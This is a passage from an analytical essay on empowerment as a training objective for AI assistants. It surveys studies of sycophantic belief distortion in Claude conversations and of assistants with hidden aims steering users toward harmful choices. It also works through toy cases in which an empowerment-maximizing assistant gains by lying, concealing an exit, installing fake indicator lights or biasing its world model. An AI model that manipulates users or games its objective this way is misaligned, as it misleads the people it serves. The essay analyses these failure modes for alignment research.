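Some attempts to reproduce the effects of power priming have also failed. Lammers and colleagues acknowledged this in their study of the usual method, in which participants recall an occasion when they had power. They suggest that the outcome depends on how easily people can recall one, which differs between populations and situations. Another study had reported that people primed with power played better golf and darts, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that power may have little or no effect on motor performance. Neither paper repeats the experiments on illusory control, so they are evidence about the priming method more than about the illusory-control finding.

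If the finding is right, an assistant could raise its user's perceived control without making any claim about the panel, by deferring to her, praising her authority and treating her as someone who gives orders. This kind of gaming would be hard to catch with a rule against false statements about buttons and doors.

### Settings that do not work

Some pedestrian crossings and lifts have buttons that do nothing. Defenders of these buttons argue that they give people a sense of control with little downside. Social media is a richer example because users can rarely check whether a setting has worked as labelled.

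In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested feed settings with an interview study and an online study. They report that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed violated their expectations, users often held themselves responsible, even if the setting was operating at random. Experience therefore gives limited protection against a false claim that a setting works, because a feed is complicated enough for users to explain the failure away.

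A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 762 American adults to browse one of five versions of a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Two versions had no setting. One had a slider that selected posts by popularity, another had a placebo slider that looked the same but selected posts at random, and the last had a button that only swapped the first two threads. Participants then rated how satisfied they were and how much control they had felt.

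Vaccaro and colleagues found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, but the largest difference between any two groups in the new experiment was 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments recruited Twitter users to match the original conditions more closely, and the combined data from 123 participants again showed only a small effect. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the original feed showed ten posts at a time. Moving the slider let people see more posts, so even a slider that ignored popularity was somewhat useful.

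They estimate that using the placebo slider raised the probability that a participant felt in control from 8% to 12%. The working slider had a similar or slightly smaller effect, and the plausible ranges for both sliders include no effect. Fewer than a third of the people with a slider chose to use it, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Still, there is no sign that people felt more in control with the working slider than with the placebo.

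How much control the placebo slider gave depends on the outcome variable. Each of its seven positions showed a different seventh of the shuffled feed. If the outcome is which posts appear, both sliders have a capacity of log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the outcome is the popularity of the posts, which the slider was labeled as controlling, the placebo slider gives roughly 0 bits. The person knew that moving it would change the feed but was mistaken about what the change would be.

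In the follow-ups, people who had a slider but never touched it seemed to feel more in control than people without one, yet they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that these participants took the question about control to mean whether they could change the feed, while those who had used a slider took it to mean whether they had succeeded. Channel capacity is closer to the first meaning. An assistant that estimated subjective empowerment from answers to "Did you feel in control?" would mix the two meanings.

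Offering a setting can also make content seem worse to the people who choose it. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed all participants the same posts and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political posts. People offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who asked for it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had never had the choice. The filter had raised their expectations, so they seem to have judged the posts more strictly.

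Real changes to an interface can also affect how much control people feel they have. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), people felt significantly more agency over a TikTok feed when they had to start each video themselves. Participants most liked a version that divided the feed into pages, but its measured effects were subtler, so people's preferences are evidently a poor guide to how much control they feel.

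### Distorted beliefs in conversations with an assistant

Unlike a feed or a lottery, an assistant based on a language model can confirm a person's false belief, elaborate on it and answer her doubts. As far as public information shows, developers have not trained the assistants in the following studies on an empowerment objective, so the studies do not test one. They can still show what happens to people's beliefs and choices, and how people rate the result.

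The largest body of usage data comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, including the lead author, work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

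Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to the person and explicitly set capacities aside, which is nearly the reverse of measuring empowerment in bits. By their definition, someone who knows that her panel is dead need not be disempowered, although she has 0 bits of control. The definition does cover the mistake of someone who takes a crossed panel for a straight one, which neither capacity reflects.

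A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, or what she did afterwards. The study therefore measures "situational disempowerment potential", meaning the potential of a conversation to lead to one of these three results. Claude models did the rating. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion:

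| Kind of potential | Example of a moderate case | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across her life |

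The most common severe kind was reality distortion potential, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The rates varied by subject. Some moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture and on healthcare and wellness. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%, so findings from studies of coding assistants may not generalize to other uses.

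The most common cause of reality distortion was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant agreed emphatically with what the user already believed. The next was false precision about things nobody could know, and outright invention was rare. The distortions were most often about what other people were thinking. Users mostly sought this confirmation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. The user typically supplied the false belief and the assistant strengthened it, whereas the lie on the panel starts with the assistant.

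Some conversations showed signs that the potential had become actual. In 0.048% of conversations, users adopted a false belief and showed it, for instance by acting on it. In 0.018%, they took actions they seemed to regret. These figures are probably underestimates, because users who never recognize the mistake, or never return to complain, leave no trace. The ratings are also imprecise. The larger model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but it could still confuse neighbouring levels. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person over time.

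### How users and preference models rated these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all conversations. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their values or judgment, probably because the signs of such cases include expressions of regret, which show that the users had noticed the distortion.

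The comparison does not show that users preferred the distortion itself. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings are also an unusual group. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, but the study could not separate changes in the model from changes in who used it, who left ratings and what users disclosed.

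Approval and subjective empowerment can also move in opposite directions. Some of the conversations concerned secret persecution by family members, employers or intelligence services, and others concerned supernatural powers. Confirming either belief might please the user, but a person who thinks hidden enemies determine what happens to her will probably feel less in control than before, while a person who thinks she has supernatural powers will feel more in control. An assistant maximizing subjective empowerment would therefore have a reason to encourage the belief in supernatural powers and argue against the belief in persecution, whatever the evidence for either.

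In a situation similar to the experiments on power, some users in the sample had the assistant call them "Master" and obey. Sharma and colleagues found these cases by accident, because their classifier was designed to detect users who submitted to the assistant. They note that such exchanges might inflate a person's sense of authority or control, but they did not measure whether this happened.

Ratings matter most when developers train on them. A preference model learns to predict which answers people favour, and developers use its score as a reward when training the assistant. To test whether such a model encourages disempowering replies, the researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a preference model pick the best of a growing number of them, and counted how many of the chosen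 replies were disempowering. As the number of replies to choose from grew, this count would fall if the model penalized disempowering replies and rise if it favoured them.

The rate barely changed in either direction. The preference model, which its developers had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, was therefore better than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did not remove the problem. The grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, and the prompts were artificial. With those reservations, the test does not support the idea that ordinary preference training will keep an assistant from distorting its user's beliefs.

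### Assistants with hidden objectives

Usage data cannot show that the assistant changed anyone's choices, but a randomized trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, comes closer. The researchers assigned 233 participants to hypothetical financial or emotional decisions. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or, in the emotional scenarios, blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

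The first version of the assistant aimed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering her toward a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
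| Switched to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the assistant helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had only a hidden aim, but the difference is large in both sets of figures. Giving the assistant tactics as well made little difference to people's choices, so a bad aim was enough to shift them. The tactics did make the assistant's motive easier to notice in financial decisions, where 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 13.2% when the assistant had only the aim.

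Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful. But the trial measured only their choices and opinions, not how much control they felt they had. No one lost money, which may have made participants more willing to follow advice.

The measure in bits would not have detected this manipulation. All four options remained available, so if each leads to a different outcome, the participant's objective empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits before and after the conversation. Her subjective empowerment is also 2 bits, as long as she believes that the options differ. The manipulation left her with a worse idea of which option would serve her, but the free-choice assumption excludes that from the calculation. Rewarding an assistant for either kind of empowerment would give it no incentive to manipulate her in this way, but also none to refrain if another part of its training encouraged it.

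### Errors that assistants leave uncorrected

Assistants can also leave a person's false beliefs in place without any hidden aim. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models from five developers on six kinds of behaviour they consider supportive of human agency, using 500 messages from simulated users for each kind. One language model wrote the messages and another graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting for specified faults. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are for an older generation of assistants.

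To check the grading, 468 people annotated 900 of the replies. The grader's scores agreed moderately with the average human score (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual people agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). Some of the disagreement is probably because it is hard to decide what counts as support for agency.

The average score for avoiding value manipulation was 41.6%, the highest of the six. The test was narrower than its name. It gave the user an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and a decision in which honouring that value meant giving up money or some other conventional benefit. An assistant lost points for steering her back towards the benefit. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and Anthropic's 23.3%, although Anthropic's did best across the whole benchmark. A measure that ignores goals might be expected to encourage assistants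 to respect unusual ones. This test shows whether they do, but not whether they would mislead the user about the facts.

The test of correcting misinformation is closer to the panel. The simulated user sent a dense paragraph containing one false claim and made no explicit request, so the assistant had to raise the error unprompted. The average score was 30.7%, and developers' averages ranged from 22.2% for Google to 34.8% for Anthropic. Assistants typically replied without mentioning the false claim.

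These assistants had no known incentive to leave the user's mistake uncorrected. An assistant rewarded for subjective empowerment would have one, but if it stayed silent, the transcript would look the same.

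## Control computed from the true environment

An assistant that maximizes objective empowerment computes its user's control from the actual wiring of the panel. The user's beliefs do not affect the score, so telling the owner of a dead panel that the buttons work leaves it at 0 bits. If half of all panels work, all four reporting policies compared earlier, including the lie, average 0.5 bits. Repairing a dead panel raises the score by 1 bit even if nobody announces the repair, and secretly disconnecting a working panel lowers it by 1 bit. The undiscovered third door is also safer, because sealing it would lower the score from 1.58 bits to 1 even though the user does not know the door exists.

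These are improvements over subjective empowerment. But because the measure ignores what she believes, it stops rewarding the lie without rewarding the truth. The assistant's words can still affect its score by influencing what she does next.

### A keypad with 1,024 codes

Suppose a keypad with ten on/off switches replaces the panel. The switches can be set to 1,024 different codes, and each code has a different effect on the building, such as opening a particular door or dimming a particular lamp. Each code always has the same effect, so her objective empowerment is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If she doesn't know what any of the codes do, a single try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the effect she wants. Trying the codes one by one without repeats would take her more than 500 tries on average, and every wrong code would do something else to the building.

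Her subjective empowerment is 0 bits if she thinks every code is equally likely to have any effect, which is closer to what she can actually do. An assistant that printed the list of codes for her would turn guessing into reliable control, but her objective empowerment would be 10 bits before and after. Speech that doesn't change the world adds nothing to objective empowerment, so any drawback to speaking, such as the time it takes or an interruption to her work, makes silence the better choice. These drawbacks can be considerable, because the full list contains about 8,800 bits of information (the logarithm of the number of ways to assign effects to codes), while the code for one effect is ten bits long.

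The assistant would also have a reason to install the keypad, because replacing a two-button panel that she knows how to use raises the score from 1 bit to 10. An eleventh switch could add another bit. Heitzig and Potham's alternative measure, by contrast, depends on what people know and how reliably they choose. This limits how many options the assistant has reason to offer, and gives it reasons to label things and make commitments.

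Salge and colleagues define an intermediate quantity, contextual empowerment, for an agent that can recognize its situation only roughly. It is the average of the capacities in the situations that the agent can tell apart. Suppose that the first five switches select a floor and the other five select an effect on that floor. A person who knows only the floor settings has 5 bits of contextual empowerment and gets the effect she wants once in 32 tries. Objective empowerment assumes that she knows the state exactly, including information that only the assistant has.

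The measure can reward an assistant for providing information about future events. Suppose the codes will change at random overnight, and the assistant can install a screen that will show the new list. Without the screen, every code would give the person the same odds of every effect, so her capacity for tomorrow is 0 bits. The screen raises it to 10 bits if the calculation lets her react to what she sees along the way. Once the codes have changed, her capacity is 10 bits with or without the screen, so the assistant could switch it off in the morning without lowering her capacity for that day. Under the usual assumption that she chooses all her actions in advance, even installing the screen the night before does not raise her capacity.

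### Knowing that one can and knowing how

Logicians who study ability have found the same gap. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman proposed in 1997, can express that an agent has a strategy that guarantees some result whatever everyone else does. A strategy assigns an action to every state of the world, and the logic assumes that agents always know which state they are in. A later extension added operators for knowledge, but Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007) use the example of a bank robbery in *Constructive Knowledge* to show that this did not solve the problem.

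In their example, a banker knows the five-digit code of a safe and changes it from time to time. A robber doesn't know the code, and typing a wrong one locks him in the vault. Yet one rule would open the safe every time: if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on. The extended logic counts this rule as a strategy, so it implies that the robber can open the safe, and even that he knows he can.

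The usual fix is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) adopts this requirement as the classical treatment of ability under imperfect information. The requirement excludes the robber's rule, because he would have to react to a code he cannot see. But typing 23087 in every state is also a uniform strategy, and it works if the banker has already set the code to 23087. The robber knows that some uniform strategy works, but he doesn't know which one.

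Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*. For every code the safe might have, he could type something that opens it. Knowledge *de re* would require a single entry that opens the safe whichever of those codes it has. Jamroga and Ågotnes call the second kind constructive knowledge. In their logic, an agent has an ability in this sense only if a single strategy succeeds in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

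Objective empowerment is computed from the actual assignment of codes to effects, so it measures whether suitable actions exist. Requiring uniform strategies would not lower the keypad's 10 bits, because typing any particular code is a uniform strategy. Learning that every effect has a code would not help the person much either, because this is only *de dicto* knowledge, and they still would not know which code produces which effect.

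Another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples suggests a defence of the measure. A company hires consultants to work out how to start production. The plan is feasible if the company's staff can carry it out, even if none of them could have devised it. In the logic, one group can have constructive knowledge of what another group can do, provided that it can present a strategy for them. An assistant with the list of codes is in the consultants' position, so the 10 bits are arguably real if the assistant answers when the person asks. But the score does not reward the assistant for answering, and one of the codes it withholds might be a command that stops it.

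The logic treats ability as all or nothing, so it is an incomplete measure of usable control. Under it, a person whose best code works 1,023 times in 1,024 lacks the ability, just as the robber does. The logic also assumes that the actual state is among those the agent considers possible, so it can represent someone who doesn't know how her panel works, but not someone who is certain that a crossed panel is straight.

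### The hidden exit

When the assistant sums a person's empowerment over many steps, her knowledge matters again because it affects where she goes. Suppose she is in a hub where three actions have distinguishable outcomes, so each step there scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. One action rings a bell and another switches on a light, and both leave her in the hub. The third takes her through an exit to a quiet room. If she knew about the room, she would go there immediately and choose to stay, but nothing she does in it changes anything, so each step there scores 0 bits.

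Over ten steps, an assistant that reveals the exit scores 1.585 bits, because she leaves at the first step. An assistant that conceals it scores 15.85 bits. Bricking up the exit would leave two outcomes per step and score only 10 bits. The capacity includes an exit she has never heard of, so the assistant that conceals it is rewarded both for her option to leave and for her staying. Telling her that the exit leads to a flooded cellar would also score 15.85 bits if she believed it. The objective therefore rewards lying again, even though the capacity at each step uses the true probabilities.

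Even imperfect concealment raises the score. If she chooses among the three actions at random, she will leave after about three steps on average, and the expected total is 4.67 bits, almost three times the score for telling her.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. They point out that a family with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stands in the way of having children. The assistant could do so just by failing to mention a fertility clinic. The measure treats a restriction that someone chooses the same as one that happens to her. In the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues, the arm with the cheese scores 0 bits, the same as the arm with the shock, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent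 to the agent's death.

The incentive reverses if the exit leads to a place with many options. Suppose it opens into a market hall with 16 distinguishable outcomes, or 4 bits a step. Getting her to leave at the first step raises the ten-step total from 15.85 bits to 37.59. Ellis and colleagues say one advantage of empowerment is that it helps people quickly reach states with many choices, and a person who wants those choices would benefit from hearing about the hall. But if she would rather stay in the hub, the assistant gains just as much by talking her into leaving.

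Discounting weakens both incentives by multiplying each step's score by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, the second step counts half as much as the first, and the third a quarter as much.

| What happens over ten steps | No discounting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays in the hub, unaware of the exit | 15.85 bits | 10.32 bits | 3.17 bits |
| She stays in the hub because the exit is bricked up | 10 bits | 6.51 bits | 2.00 bits |
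| She leaves for the quiet room | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
| She leaves for the market hall | 37.59 bits | 23.64 bits | 5.58 bits |

Concealing the quiet room gains 14.26 bits without discounting and 1.58 bits with γ = 0.5. A separate 2-bit reward for honesty would outweigh the second gain but not the first. Discounting alone never makes honesty rank higher, and it makes the assistant give little weight to the future. With γ = 0.5, everything the person could do in the hub after the fifth step is worth about a tenth of a bit, so the assistant would give up all of it for a slightly larger immediate gain.

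Replacing the sum with a constraint would not help. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could use their measure of power as a constraint, for example by never letting it fall. If developers applied that rule to channel capacity, it would forbid the assistant from telling her about the quiet room.

They also write that a robot maximizing channel capacity would not model human beliefs. The capacity formula indeed has no term for beliefs, but an assistant can conceal information without modeling beliefs. It could learn by trial and error that its totals are higher when it withholds certain information.

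### Errors in the assistant's world model

An assistant has to compute objective empowerment from its own world model, so in practice the result is the assistant's belief about the person's control. If it learned about the panel with the lamp and the timer only from records of her button presses, it could conclude that the buttons control the doors. It would then credit her with 1 bit of control that she doesn't have, and would see nothing to repair.

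Maximization makes such errors worse because it favours changes whose benefits are overestimated. Suppose the assistant compares 100 possible changes to a building, none of which would help, and its estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The best-looking change will typically appear to add about 0.25 bits.

Heitzig and Potham warn of a more systematic fault. They say that problems in training the world model, or in choosing its level of detail or the set of possible goals, could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and so to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives the same warning about the parameters that describe people, including how reliably they pursue their goals.

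This could happen, for example, if the training signal that rewards the assistant for high empowerment also adjusts its world model. A change that made people look more capable would then raise the reward as effectively as a real repair. An assistant that updates its beliefs correctly has no such incentive to distort its model when it inspects a panel. Capacity is convex in beliefs, so by the assistant's own estimate an honest test cannot lower its expected score. The danger arises if its updating is biased or if it can influence which evidence reaches the model, because it could then deceive itself about how capable people are.

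Errors about people can also be self-confirming. If the model wrongly predicts that nobody would use a certain exit, the assistant has no reason to mention it, so nobody uses it and the data match the prediction. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that models used for decisions will sometimes make predictions that affect what they predict. As a possible remedy, they suggest counterfactual querying, which roughly means asking the model what would happen if nobody acted on its answer.

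Their main precaution against model error is soft maximization. The robot chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. If an error makes one of two actions look 1 bit better, a robot with β = 1 takes it twice as often as the other, and a robot with β = 10 takes it 1,024 times as often. A low β limits the damage from small errors but makes bad choices more frequent when the estimates are right. Soft maximization gives little protection against the hidden exit. Even with β = 1, it favours concealment by 19,683 to 1 when applied to the undiscounted ten-step totals.

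### AvE, an early implementation

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, presented what they believed was the first successful use of the idea of empowerment to assist real people. Their assistant learns by trial and error to maximize a discounted sum of

R = R_original + c · E_human

The assistant's reward is the sum of two terms. The first covers general aims, such as avoiding collisions, and the second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight c. The person's decisions are part of the environment the assistant learns from. This kind of sum can reward the assistant for an exit that the person doesn't know about.

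In the first test, a simulated person stood on a grid with heavy blocks around her. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square she wanted to reach. When she started in the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from her movements always succeeded if it considered only two squares and one was correct. If it considered every square, it succeeded in 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence of her goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference with the two-square list.

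On the grid, the program could count the distinct reachable states. This would have been too slow for a continuous task with real users, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. The program simulated ten random action sequences from the current state and measured the variance of the final positions.

A higher variance does not always mean a higher capacity. If a person can reach two points 10 metres apart, the variance of equally likely final positions is 25 and her capacity is 1 bit. If she can reach eleven points spaced a metre apart over the same distance, the variance falls to 10 but her capacity rises to 3.46 bits. A gust that threw her to either end with equal probability, regardless of her actions, would also give a variance of 25, but her capacity would be 0 bits. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance as a proxy assumes that noise is weak and similar in every state.

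The user study used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's inputs. It was rewarded for landing in the right place, but it could not see the flags and had to rely on the player's last 20 inputs. Twenty people practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 with each of two copilots, in an order that varied from person to person. One copilot also received the empowerment bonus. Participants landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

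Their sense of control changed less clearly. Participants rated whether they had sufficient control over the lander on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Of the seven survey statements about the copilots, only the one about making parts of the task easier showed a significant difference. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out a real effect on perceived control. Judging by participants' comments, one reason for mixed feelings may be that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters.

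In simulations, Du and colleagues tried values of the weight c from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing the landing. Landing is like the quiet room in this respect, because a craft that has landed has few places left to go. The study therefore supports using empowerment as a bonus alongside a task reward, and suggests that using it alone is risky.

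The setting was also favourable because the players could see the craft, the ground and the flags, so they knew more about the task than the copilot did. The main thing hidden from them was how the copilot behaved. Nobody told them how its two versions differed, and they had to learn from play how each would alter their commands. The copilot could act only through the thrusters, so it could not tell them anything or keep an exit from them. Myers and colleagues, who developed the approach further, acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that the person and the assistant share the same state space. They planned to test it in settings where the assistant sees only part of the person's state, which is the reverse of the keypad case, where the person lacks information.

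## Whether an outcome is what the person sees or what happens

A person's empowerment depends on what counts as an outcome, even when it is calculated from the true action-outcome probabilities. For the panel, the outcome could be which door opens or what she sees after pressing a button. An assistant that controls a display can change what she sees without affecting the doors.

### Why the original measure stops at the sensors

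Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent in its surroundings with three variables: its action, the state of the world and its sensor reading. The action affects the next state of the world, which affects the next sensor reading. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the action to the later sensor reading, with the state of the world as an intermediate step. They define it this way partly because they want a drive that an organism or robot can compute from its own sensor data and world model. Their 2013 introduction adds that an agent has to sense that it caused an effect in order to reproduce it. They compare empowerment to a combination of controllability (influence on the world) and observability (perception of it), two ideas from control theory.

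Klyubin and colleagues used a simulated agent that can push a box around a grid to show that empowerment depends on the agent's sensors. If the sensors report only the agent's own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If they also report the box's position, the agent's empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. The agent can do the same things in both versions. If the box is too heavy to push, sensing its position doesn't change the agent's empowerment.

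This version of the measure has an advantage for an assistant because it rewards giving the person feedback. Suppose the panel works but the doors are around a corner, where she can't see or hear them. The capacity from her buttons to her senses is 0 bits, and a camera with a screen would raise it to 1 bit. The screen would also let her discover crossed wiring. The capacity from her buttons to the doors is 1 bit with or without the camera, so an assistant scored on that capacity would have no reason to install one.

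### Indicator lights on a dead panel

Suppose the panel is dead and the doors are still out of sight. The assistant installs two lights labelled "door 1 open" and "door 2 open", and wires each light directly to its button. The capacity to the doors is still 0 bits, but the capacity to the lights is 1 bit, even under the true probabilities, because the lights do respond to the buttons. If the assistant is scored on what she sees, it gets 1 bit for installing the lights but nothing for repairing the panel unless she can also see the doors.

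A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, shows what is unusual about these lights. Let A be the button, X the state of the doors and O what she sees. If her actions affect what she sees only through the doors, the variables form a chain:

A → X → O, and therefore I(A;O) ≤ I(A;X)

The step from X to O can lose information about the button but cannot add any, because O depends on nothing else that carries such information. This is true for every pattern of pressing, so the capacity from the button to O cannot exceed the capacity from the button to X. For example, if a loose contact opens the wrong door one time in ten, the capacity from the button to the doors is 0.53 bits. If she watches the doors through a misted window and mistakes one for the other one time in ten, she sees the matching door open 82% of the time, and the capacity from the button to what she sees is 0.32 bits.

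The lights break the chain by adding a second path from the buttons to her eyes that bypasses the doors. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft prepared with help from a language model, excludes such bypasses by defining "state-mediated observation control" as the influence on observations that passes through a change in the world. The draft also proves that, when a bypass exists, the capacity to the percept can exceed the capacity to the state by at most the largest uncertainty about the percept that remains once the state is known. On the dead panel, knowing that door 1 is open leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the lights, so the assistant can fake the whole bit.

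| Panel | What she sees | Capacity to the doors | Capacity to what she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The doors | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Working | Nothing | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Dead | The doors | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Dead | Lights wired to the buttons | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Crossed | Lights wired to the buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If capacity is higher at the lights than at the doors, there must be a bypass, but equal capacities do not rule one out. On the crossed panel, both capacities are 1 bit, even though the lights always indicate the wrong door. A better test is to hold both doors shut, press the buttons and check whether the lights still respond.

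Csaky shows that agreement between the two capacities on ordinary panels is not enough to justify using the percept as a stand-in for the doors. The possible loss depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies across everything the assistant could do. If the person can see the doors, a repair raises both scores by 1 bit, while fake lights raise only the percept score. An assistant that maximizes the percept score may therefore add nothing to her control of the doors. If it could not wire up its own lights, it would have to make the repair.

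### Effects the person never perceives

Measuring outcomes as world states has the opposite fault. Suppose the assistant connects the ten-switch keypad to a sealed memory chip that stores the last code entered, and nobody will ever read the chip. Each of the 1,024 codes leaves the chip in a different state, so the capacity from the keypad to the world state is 10 bits, yet the person would notice no difference if the chip were removed. An assistant scored this way could earn a high score by installing such chips instead of repairing anything.

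Some effects that a person can't perceive should still count, however. A person who writes a will decides who inherits her house, though she won't be there to see it happen. If her empowerment is measured by what she perceives, the will adds nothing to it, and an assistant could secretly replace the will without lowering its score. Measuring empowerment over world states instead would count the will, but it would also count the chip. The difference is that she cares about the house, and empowerment was meant to work without information about what she cares about.

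The "world state" can also include the indicator lights, since they are part of the world. If it includes them as well as the doors, the dead panel with the fake lights also has 1 bit of empowerment at the state level, and the data-processing inequality no longer reveals a problem. State-level measurement excludes the fake only if the developer specifies that only the doors count.

### Choosing which differences count

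Some recent papers make this choice explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix called the sensor to select the components of the state that the agent seeks to control, and the identity matrix selects all of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the whole sequence of world states as the outcome. It assumes that the person observes the state as she acts and can react to it, so its model doesn't cover a display that misreports the doors.

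Measured empowerment can change considerably when the outcome is a sequence of states instead of only the final state. Suppose each press on a working panel opens the door the person chooses and closes the other. After two presses, the final position of the doors depends only on the second press, which gives 1 bit. The sequence of positions depends on both presses and gives 2 bits.

A very detailed outcome variable can make the measure useless. Wilson and colleagues found this in the standard software version of the T-maze. Its 24 observations combine four positions, three rewards (cheese, shock or nothing) and two contexts. Each action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. As long as these sets don't overlap, their size and whether the agent can choose within them make no difference to the mutual information.

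Their remedy is to compute empowerment over only the relevant parts of the observation, or those the agent has preferences about. In this maze, that would be only the reward. Visiting the cue then raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, as in their simplified maze, but only because someone has specified what the agent cares about.

The person at the dead panel can feel which button is under her finger, so she has the same problem as the agent in the standard maze. If her percepts include touch, she has 1 bit of empowerment before the assistant installs any lights. The 2013 introduction considers an agent that senses every action it has taken. On a large open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put reaches any of 61 squares in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. If its sensors also record its moves, all 3,125 sequences count as different outcomes, and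 its empowerment is 11.61 bits wherever it stands. An assistant could similarly raise its user's empowerment by this measure if it showed her a history of her clicks, even if the clicks did nothing.

### When an aligned assistant withholds observations

A rule that an assistant should never reduce what a person can observe, which the fake lights might suggest, would sometimes rule out the best available help. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a model where a person and an assistant want exactly the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. Each sees only part of the world. An optimal pair of policies earns the highest expected reward the two can achieve together, so any concealment in it is for the person's benefit.

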